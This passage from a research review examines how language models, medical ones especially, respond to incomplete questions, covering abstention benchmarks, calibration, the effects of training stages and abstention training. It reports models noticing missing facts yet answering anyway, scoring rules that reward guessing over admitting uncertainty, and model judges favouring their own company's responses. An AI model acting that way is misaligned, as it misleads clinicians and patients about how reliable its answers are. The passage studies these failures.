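The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. Suppose the right answer has a probability of at least 0.15 on 90% of complete questions but on only 75% of incomplete ones. With a cut-off of 0.85, chosen using complete questions, the sets would then contain the right answer for only 75% of incomplete questions. The sets might not get larger, so their size might not reveal the problem. A model with a strong domain prior could give a wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.05,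 producing a set containing only the wrong answer.

Setting a new cut-off using incomplete questions would restore the 90% coverage if future questions were incomplete in similar ways. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage could be much lower for patients whose notes lack the most important facts.

### The effect of offering a way out

Machcha and colleagues conclude that giving the models an option to abstain changed their uncertainty and behaviour much more than removing facts did. The table shows the average set size on MedQA under the first scoring method, again without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

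| Version | Options available | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 4.15 | 3.39 | 2.32 |
| Complete, may abstain | 6 | 4.77 | 4.29 | 2.70 |
| Fact removed | 5 | 4.25 | 3.69 | 2.74 |
| Fact removed, may abstain | 6 | 5.00 | 4.78 | 3.48 |

For MedGemma, adding an option to abstain enlarged the average set by 0.90 answers, while removing a fact enlarged it by only 0.30. But the extra option also raises the maximum set size, so if a model could not tell the options apart, its set would grow from five answers to six without the model becoming any less certain.

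Dividing set size by the number of options roughly corrects for the added abstention option. MedGemma's sets then contain 68% of the options on complete questions, 71% when it may abstain and 74% when a fact is missing. Removing a fact also has a larger effect than adding the abstention option for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen2.5 7B, which abstained often, adding the option still has a slightly larger effect. The claim that abstention options matter more therefore holds for some models but is weaker than the raw set sizes suggest.

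When a multiple-choice question lacks essential information, the safe response is to abstain, but a model can do so only if one of the choices allows it. Even when given that choice, most of these models rarely abstained.

Larger sets also may not show that a model detected that a fact was missing. The researchers appear to have set the cut-off separately for each version. If so, a model that became less accurate but no less confident would need a looser cut-off to keep 90% coverage, and its sets would grow even though its probabilities had not changed.

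### Removing the right answer

Other researchers leave the patient's facts in place and remove the correct option, as in the earlier "None of the others" tests.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in each of 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They asked each model to state its confidence and counted a wrong answer as unsafe if that confidence was above 80%.

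| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o but had the fewest unsafe answers, because it stated lower confidence. A doctor who saw the low confidence might check the answer, which offers some protection that the abstention rate doesn't measure. Llama's figures are less certain, because one table puts its wrong answers at 79.8%, lower than its share of unsafe answers, even though every unsafe answer is also wrong.

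The replacement option also describes the problem poorly. The question still contains all the information needed to work out the answer, but that answer is no longer on the list. A doctor who knew the answer might reasonably refuse to say that the information was insufficient, so some of the models' apparent failures may come from the option's wording.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the correct option and added warnings that details might be missing. The strongest warning lowered GPT-4o's average confidence only from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers interpret such small changes as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But they had not removed any facts, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed about the same, so the questions themselves did not justify a large fall in confidence.

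In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) used a more accurate replacement option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that such an option might be right. On 200 MedMCQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time. The rates were 62% to 84% in the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, which also used MedMCQA questions. Newer models, clearer instructions and a better replacement option could each have contributed to the difference.

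Afrasyab also deleted the patient's case from MedQA questions, leaving only the final question and the answer options, and added an option stating that there was not enough information. Across 300 questions, the models chose a specific diagnosis or treatment 9% to 22% of the time. On MedMCQA, the rate was 86% to 92%, but Afrasyab attributes this to the test's short questions, which a model can often answer from the part that remained. Treating these answers as unsafe would penalise models for answering questions that were still complete.

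All nine models in these two studies are general-purpose, so the results can't show whether medical training helps or harms. The earlier comparisons of Aloe-Beta and Marmoka with their parent model are flawed but more relevant to that question.

### Who decides whether an answer is safe

Patients don't usually provide a list of options. To test a more natural setting, Afrasyab took 50 health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A response counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

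One shortened message asked for a three-month plan to address mild postpartum depression. The user said she had given birth six weeks earlier and had good support and no harmful thoughts. GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without noting that important details might be missing, and the judge marked this as overconfident. A clinician might reasonably see the plan as useful provisional advice, so the rating depends heavily on the judge.

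The same four models also served as judges, each rating its own responses and those of the others. The table shows the share of responses that each judge considered appropriate.

| Responses from | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Opus 4.8 | Judged by Grok 4.3 | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
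| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, GPT-5.5 came second, with 14% of its responses marked as overconfident. When the other three models judged it, the figure rose to 30% and it fell to third. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently. After allowing for leniency, Afrasyab still found that judges tended to favour responses from their own company's model (p = 0.04). This was the smallest p-value the test could produce (1/24), because it compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. Afrasyab also couldn't tell whether judges favoured their own company or a familiar writing style, because the study included only one model per company.

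Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. One considered 52% appropriate and the other 70%. The four judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%, so all were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but at least one was stricter than the other clinician. The clinicians agreed on only 74% of the responses. Afrasyab suggests that the disagreement may reflect two defensible policies, asking before advising and giving conditional advice while acknowledging the uncertainty.

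Agreement among the judges did not guarantee that a response was safe. All four judges approved 31 of the 50 responses, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

The deletions were crude. The 50 responses came from 33 shortened messages, of which 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered and seven asked for administrative or rewriting tasks. Missing information is easier to notice when a message stops mid-word than when a fluent message omits a drug allergy. Afrasyab, whose company funded the study, assessed the shortened messages and also served as a third rater, but the comparison with the two independent clinicians doesn't depend on his ratings.

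The study did not test a specialised model. A similar comparison between a medical model and the general-purpose model it was trained from would also need clinicians' ratings. Extra training can change how a model expresses doubt, and an automated judge's scores might depend more on the phrasing than on the safety of the advice.

### Deleted words

Deleting words at random may leave essential information intact. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) tested "redaction" by removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the words from tweets, medical abstracts and questions about clinical notes. In one example, "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes) became "scleral". A model with the patient's note could probably recover the missing word, so this deletion is closer to surface noise than to a missing test result.

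Redaction did more harm than typos or replacing words with others that sound alike. In one summary of 24 results for each type of damage, four results fell to less than half of their original level under redaction, and none did under the other two. The study seems to count accuracy, precision, recall and F1 separately, so the 24 results are not independent experiments, and a single bad condition could account for all four large drops.

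The study included one specialised model, BlueBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on medical text. Across all types of damage to the tweets and abstracts, none of BlueBERT's 72 results fell by more than half, compared with 12 of 72 for GPT and three of 72 for Llama. Training on the tasks is a more likely explanation for this than medical pretraining. Joshi had trained BlueBERT on labelled examples of both tasks, while GPT and Llama had only five examples in the prompt. BlueBERT also did well on the tweets, where the task was to identify the writer's sentiment and medical knowledge should matter little. The study did not test BlueBERT on question answering.

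Losing information can even raise a model's score. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (tumour). When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the official label. Both labels seem reasonable for the original text, so the improvement shows only that the changes removed the model's evidence for "neoplasm".

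### Asking for the missing fact

A model that lacks a fact it needs could ask for it, much as a doctor would often order a missing test. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset and presented each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the available evidence, which produced 200 cases. The models were not told how much evidence was missing. A model that chose to ask was shown a list of the hidden facts, picked one and received the answer from the patient's record. It then had to diagnose or defer.

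Given the same evidence, at least two of the three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) made different choices in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in 50% when it had all of it. With all the evidence, Gemini asked in only 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. Qwen's requests may have been reasonable, because even a complete DDXPlus record may leave a diagnosis uncertain, but a model that asks this often could slow a clinic down.

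Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen's questions were useful by comparing facts Qwen chose with facts drawn at random from the same hidden evidence, in 105 cases. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after a chosen fact and 57.1% after a random one. The 10.5-point difference is borderline, since its 95% interval (1 to 20 points) excludes zero but a second test gave a p-value of 0.052. The chosen facts did not reliably increase the number of correct diagnoses, so they may have lowered Qwen's threshold for making a diagnosis without giving it more useful information.

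The option to ask also changed which cases Qwen tried to diagnose. With it, Qwen avoided some of the wrong diagnoses it made when it could only diagnose or abstain, but also gave up some of the correct ones. A hospital's preference between the two versions would depend on the harm of an error and the cost of a clinician's time, as in the pregnancy example.

*MediQ* (2024) gave models only part of a patient's information and let them ask follow-up questions, which is harder than choosing from a list of hidden facts. Llama 3 and GPT-4 struggled to obtain the information they needed, and, according to Yang and Wu's summary, simply prompting models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse. MediQ-Expert, a system designed to judge its own confidence better before answering, improved the results, so deciding when to stop asking may matter as much as choosing what to ask.

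These interactive results all come from general-purpose models. Google's comparison of MedGemma with Gemma on AgentClinic, where both models questioned a simulated patient, is still the more direct evidence on the effect of medical training. But a correct diagnosis doesn't show whether the model found the decisive fact or guessed well without it. Checking that would require a record of the facts each model requested before answering, and a second set of patients whose missing facts pointed to a different diagnosis.

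## What instruction tuning does to behaviour under uncertainty

Most of the models in the missing-information tests guessed even when the test let them abstain. A medical model may have learned to guess from its parent model's general training, the later training on medical questions and answers, or both. Researchers have measured the effect of each training stage mainly in general-purpose models, and only a few comparisons are between a medical model and its parent.

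### How training on answers rewards answering

Instruction tuning raises the probability of the response paired with each request in the training data. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 1,000 of those requests. If all of them are paired with definite answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" zero probability. If 100 are paired with "I don't know", the loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 10%.

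To learn which requests call for abstention, the model needs examples with a visible pattern, such as a question about a dose that omits the patient's weight. Examples in which the answer to a difficult but complete question is "I don't know" would instead teach the model to decline difficult questions.

Scoring can push in the same direction. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing work by Kalai and colleagues, points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a wrong answer instead cost w points and a right one earned 1, a model with probability p of being right should answer only if

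p − w(1 − p) > 0, which means p > w / (1 + w).

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and deducts w points for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% if w = 1, and above 75% if w = 3. If w = 0, as on most benchmarks, it should always answer. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their benchmark scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

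### Calibration error

A model can express uncertainty without abstaining, by giving its answer a low probability. That helps a user only if the probabilities are accurate. To check this, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

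Here is an example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 7.5 |

If typing errors reduce the number of right answers in the three bins to 9, 12 and 30 while the model's confidence stays the same, accuracy falls from 69% to 51% and the calibration error rises from 12 to 30 points. Both change by 18 points because the model was already overconfident or exactly calibrated in every bin and its confidence did not change. In an underconfident model, a fall in accuracy would at first reduce the calibration error by bringing accuracy closer to the stated confidence.

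A low calibration error does not guarantee useful warnings. If the same model had given 69% confidence to every answer to a clean input, its calibration error would have been zero, but a clinician could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

### One model through its training

The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 from the base version of Llama 3.1 by instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It published the model after every stage, which makes the effect of each stage easier to see. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested each version on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

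The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: questions with no known answer, questions that rest on a false premise, questions of opinion, questions about events after the model's training, questions where the user's intention is unclear, and questions whose context lacks a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose. In the table, "abstention" is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Both measures are averages over the datasets.

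| Training completed | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Instruction tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Instruction tuning lowered the abstention rate by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 8 points in the larger one. Preference tuning then added 10 points in both models, and reinforcement learning reduced the rate by 2 points and 1 point, respectively. Over the whole process, abstention rose by 7 points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger one. The average result therefore does not fit the idea that training on answers steadily teaches a model to answer everything.

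It fits better for questions whose context lacks a necessary fact, the group closest to an incomplete patient record. On these questions, Tülu's training lowered the abstention rate below the base model's, with a sharp fall during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few prompts of this kind, but they did not test this by adding more. The same explanation would account for the improvement in the other groups if the data contained more examples of how to handle false premises or questions about the future.

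The comparison with the base model needs some caution, because a model without instruction tuning may ramble in a way that can be mistaken for doubt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified each response as abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also stated whether abstention was the right response, which could have influenced its classifications. Because the prompt included this information for every model tested, the differences between training stages are probably more reliable than the individual scores.

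Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, 15 percentage points more than the final Tülu 3 of the same size. Both started from the same base model, so the choice of training data and methods can matter more than whether a model has had instruction tuning. Size made little difference among Meta's models, as the 70B and 405B versions abstained on 64% and 68%.

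When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all patient information from MediQ's medical questions, even the better models almost never abstained. The multiple-choice format may have encouraged them to pick an option, as in MedAbstain.

### Reasoning training

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice when a fact is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from.

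| Model | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (parent) | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct (parent) | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models more accurate and much less likely to abstain. Their abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24, which the paper reports as 24%. Relative to the parent models' rates, these are drops of 30% and 39%. Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, the subjects in which the models had trained. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell.

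In one of its failures, s1.1 was asked for the speed of the top end of a ladder sliding down a wall, but the question omitted the ladder's length. The model wrote several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then considered five metres, because textbook problems often use that length, and went on to calculate.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a later comparison found a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered complete questions and how well they abstained on unanswerable ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

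They also gave 24 of the questions to people recruited online and analysed the responses of 83 of them. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than these participants. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and were scored on a simple choice between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, as often as Llama 3.3 70B, while matching s1.1's accuracy. OpenAI has not released a parent model for o1, so outsiders can't tell whether its training lowered its abstention rate.

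The results matter for medical models trained with reinforcement learning on exam questions. Exam questions always list a right answer, so the reward never favours abstention. Neither study included such a model. The loss might be smaller if the developer also trained the model on incomplete cases, as NAVER did for KMed-31B.

### Confidence after preference tuning

Pretraining encourages accurate probabilities. Suppose that, on a group of questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is

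−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training by reward has a different optimum. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The model earns most by always choosing A.

Developers limit this effect by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. In the example, the best odds for A under that objective are

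new odds = old odds × exp(difference in average reward / β).

With old odds of 7 to 3, a difference of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the new odds are about 127 to 1. The model then gives A a probability of 99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. A larger β would keep the probability closer to 70% but also weaken the effect of the reward.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the best-known early account of this change, found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the version after further training was less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several later studies that found the same. One attributes this to "preference collapse", in which training on people's preferences concentrates probability on one answer and neglects others that may be correct. Another, from 2023, attributes it mainly to instruction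 tuning and synthetic training data.

These explanations differ about which training stage causes the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) helps to separate them by training Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised training on the correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made calibration worse. Direct preference optimisation used the same correct answers as preferred responses and, for classification tasks, randomly chosen wrong labels as rejected ones. The training method must therefore have caused much of the difference.

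This does not show that ordinary instruction tuning preserves calibration. The supervised version learned from correct answers to the same kinds of question that the researchers tested, and a model should be well calibrated under those conditions. A general instruction dataset covers far more kinds of request, and many of its responses are not simply right or wrong. The chat format may also make calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

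One fix is to give less weight to training pairs in which the ranking of the two responses is uncertain. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that this lowered calibration error compared with standard preference optimisation, especially among the most confident answers. In a small test of degraded input, which added harmless distractors to the prompts, the method's calibration error stayed within 0.01 of its original value, while that of standard preference optimisation rose by 0.02. The difference is only about 0.01, and the method is general-purpose, with no medical model involved.

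### Learning unfamiliar facts

Training a model in a new field usually means teaching it new facts. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such facts made models give more wrong answers to questions they could previously answer. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked for the cause.

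The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models simple factual questions, such as the capital of a country, with many different prompts. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested them on known facts that were not in the training set.

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learned in two phases. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When trained without the unknown facts, the model ended at 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from learning the format.

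There are several possible causes. One is that a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Another is that the model runs out of room and loses old facts as it stores new ones. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. A simple model of memory predicts

change in an old fact's scores ∝ learning rate × effect on the candidate answers × similarity between the new and old subjects.

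To test this, they taught the model about invented places. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate groups mixed pieces of both. Every group had 10,000 places and the same training. The table shows how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, and how much accuracy on real places fell.

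| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mostly realistic | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most four for codes. If the cause were just a learned habit of answering or a lack of capacity, codes should have caused a similar drop.

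This is good evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence about why they guess. The researchers counted an error only if the model had known the answer before training. They did not measure how often it answered questions that it had never been able to answer or that lacked a necessary fact. The same training could still make the model more likely to answer such questions, and the error count would not show it.

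The result suggests a risk in medicine, where drug names often share parts, as ceftriaxone, cefotaxime and ceftazidime do. Teaching a model about a new antibiotic might disturb what it has learned about similarly named ones. The study did not include a medical model, though, and its training presented isolated facts in a fixed format over many passes, whereas the usual continued pretraining on medical articles presents a fact in many contexts, alongside related facts that the model already knows.

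*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors increased most when every training example of one type of knowledge was new, even if the rest of the data was familiar. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question and made it rely more on the surrounding words. Distractors might easily mislead a specialised model with this weakness, but the study does not appear to have tested that. Adding a small amount of known material late in training largely restored attention to the key names.

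Kaplan and colleagues tested two other remedies. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. That would suit a developer who wants to change a model's style but not its knowledge. The other remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. The model then learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and accuracy on known facts fell by about two points instead of 15. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave little protection.

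Self-distillation helped less on ordinary instruction data. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, standard training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. Much of Alpaca teaches no facts, so there was less loss of accuracy to prevent.

### Confidence in medical models and their parents

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) is the closest test of calibration in a medical model and its parent. It compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data, on two tasks based on patient records. In the first, the model has to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. In the second, it has to decide whether a word in a note is medical jargon.

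UltraMedical scored 74.1% on definitions and Llama scored 76.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On jargon, UltraMedical scored 53.1% and Llama 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. UltraMedical was more overconfident on both tasks, especially in its most confident answers. Keng and Sun show the calibration only in a chart, but they give each model's average margin between the two options on the jargon questions that only one model got right. When UltraMedical was wrong, its average margin corresponded to a probability of about 95% for the wrong option, compared with about 84% when Llama was wrong.

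UltraMedical was wrong and Llama right on 368 questions. In 367 of them, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. This looks like the effect of a domain prior, since the model tended to treat any word in a clinical note as specialised.

The answer key makes the jargon result less convincing, however. All the words were terms that experts had marked as hard for patients to understand. Keng and Sun then used a program to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled a non-medical one in Wiktionary. When UltraMedical labelled "addiction" as jargon, its answer matched the experts' original judgement. The definition task has a more reliable answer key, so its calibration result is better evidence of overconfidence.

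Keng and Sun also examined which parts of each model contributed to its answers. The two models relied on much the same parts, but UltraMedical gave more weight to some that favoured the jargon label. Reducing that weight raised its score by three points. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened tendencies its parent model already had, at least in the direct contributions this method can measure. Keng and Sun could not isolate the cause because UltraMedical's training changed several things at once and their attempts to train a controlled version did not produce a reliable model.

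Other comparisons gave mixed results. On the Finnish cancer records, MedGemma was better calibrated than Gemma at the smaller size but worse at the larger size, where it was underconfident. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that the medical models Meditron 7B and MeLLaMA 13B were better calibrated than four general-purpose models, though Meditron was overconfident in the middle of the range. Neither medical model was built from any of the four general-purpose models, most of which were smaller, so the study cannot isolate the effect of medical training.

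General-purpose models can also be overconfident on medical questions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested them on three sets of questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident, with no improvement in the larger ones. A hospital would have to measure calibration for each model it considers, because neither the label "medical" nor the model's size predicts whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, let alone by how much.

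### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete question may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway, as s1.1 did with the ladder. Better detection would help in the first case, and a change in behaviour after detection would help in the second. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separated the two by having another language model read each response's reasoning and record whether it mentioned the missing information. The overall rate is then

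abstention rate = share of gaps noticed × share of noticed gaps that lead to abstention.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3% of incomplete questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both therefore abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they detected missing information.

Failing to detect missing information was still more common than detecting it and answering anyway. Out of 100 incomplete questions, the DeepSeek model missed the gap in about 55, detected it but answered anyway in 27, and abstained in 19. The corresponding figures for the Qwen model were 47, 32 and 21. If the DeepSeek model had abstained every time it detected a gap, it would still have answered more than half of the incomplete questions.

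Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models they studied needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. The rest often consisted of repeated attempts at a solution, during which a model could come to accept an assumption.

### Training models to abstain

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model state whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. If it judges the question unanswerable, it has to stop and abstain. They taught this format with 1,091 examples and then used reinforcement learning on complete and incomplete problems, mostly in maths. They compared this with prompting the original model to check for missing information first, and with reinforcement learning without the new format.

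| Model and method | Gaps noticed | Abstained, incomplete | Abstained, complete | Correct, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain reinforcement | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
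| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, plain reinforcement | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained in more than 99% of cases where they detected a gap. The format makes this almost automatic, because the model must stop after giving its verdict. More impressively, the share of gaps that the DeepSeek model detected rose from 45% to 89%. Qwen detected no more gaps after training than with the prompt, and its abstention rate was less than seven percentage points higher.

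Judge-Then-Solve needlessly abstains on 5% to 8% of complete questions, and its rate of correct answers falls by four or five points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often real questions are incomplete. If an unsupported answer to an incomplete question is as bad as losing a correct answer to a complete one, Judge-Then-Solve does better than the original model once about 7% of questions are incomplete. The threshold is lower if unsupported answers do more harm, as they often would in medicine.

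The reward used in the training explains what kind of abstention it teaches. On an incomplete question, abstaining earns 1 and answering 0. On a complete one, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. Let q be the probability that a question is incomplete, and a the model's chance of answering correctly if it is complete. Abstaining has the higher expected reward only if

2q − 1 > (1 − q)a, which means q > (1 + a) / (2 + a).

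For a = 0.9, the model should abstain only when it assigns a probability of at least 66% to something being missing. On a complete question that is too hard for it, a wild guess earns a higher reward than an answer of "I don't know". The training therefore teaches a model to recognise incomplete questions, but not questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

The tests included MediQ, but the main results pool its medical questions with maths, science and history questions. Gu and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, so part of the difference between methods could be due to chance. They also report the share of gaps that Qwen detected after plain reinforcement learning as 77.8% in one place and 69.4% in another.

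Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping soon after they identified missing information. Their reward, called SURE, is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions the missing information. If a model mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that k stayed about the same or fell.

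The paper reports results for four trained models, three with about four billion parameters and one with eight billion. The results show abstention on unanswerable questions rising by 17.5 points on average, although the abstract gives a gain of 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A general penalty on length shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by nine points. The paper's main figures do not separate needless abstention from wrong answers, so the three-point loss could include either.

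A simpler reward, which credited correct answers and appropriate abstentions and ignored length, also raised abstention and lowered accuracy by only two points. Reinforcement learning had slightly reduced abstention in Tülu 3, where training rewarded checkable answers. It increased abstention in these experiments because the training data included unanswerable questions and the reward credited declining them. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the prompt always warned that information might be missing, so the gain could be smaller on a doctor's hurried question with no such warning.
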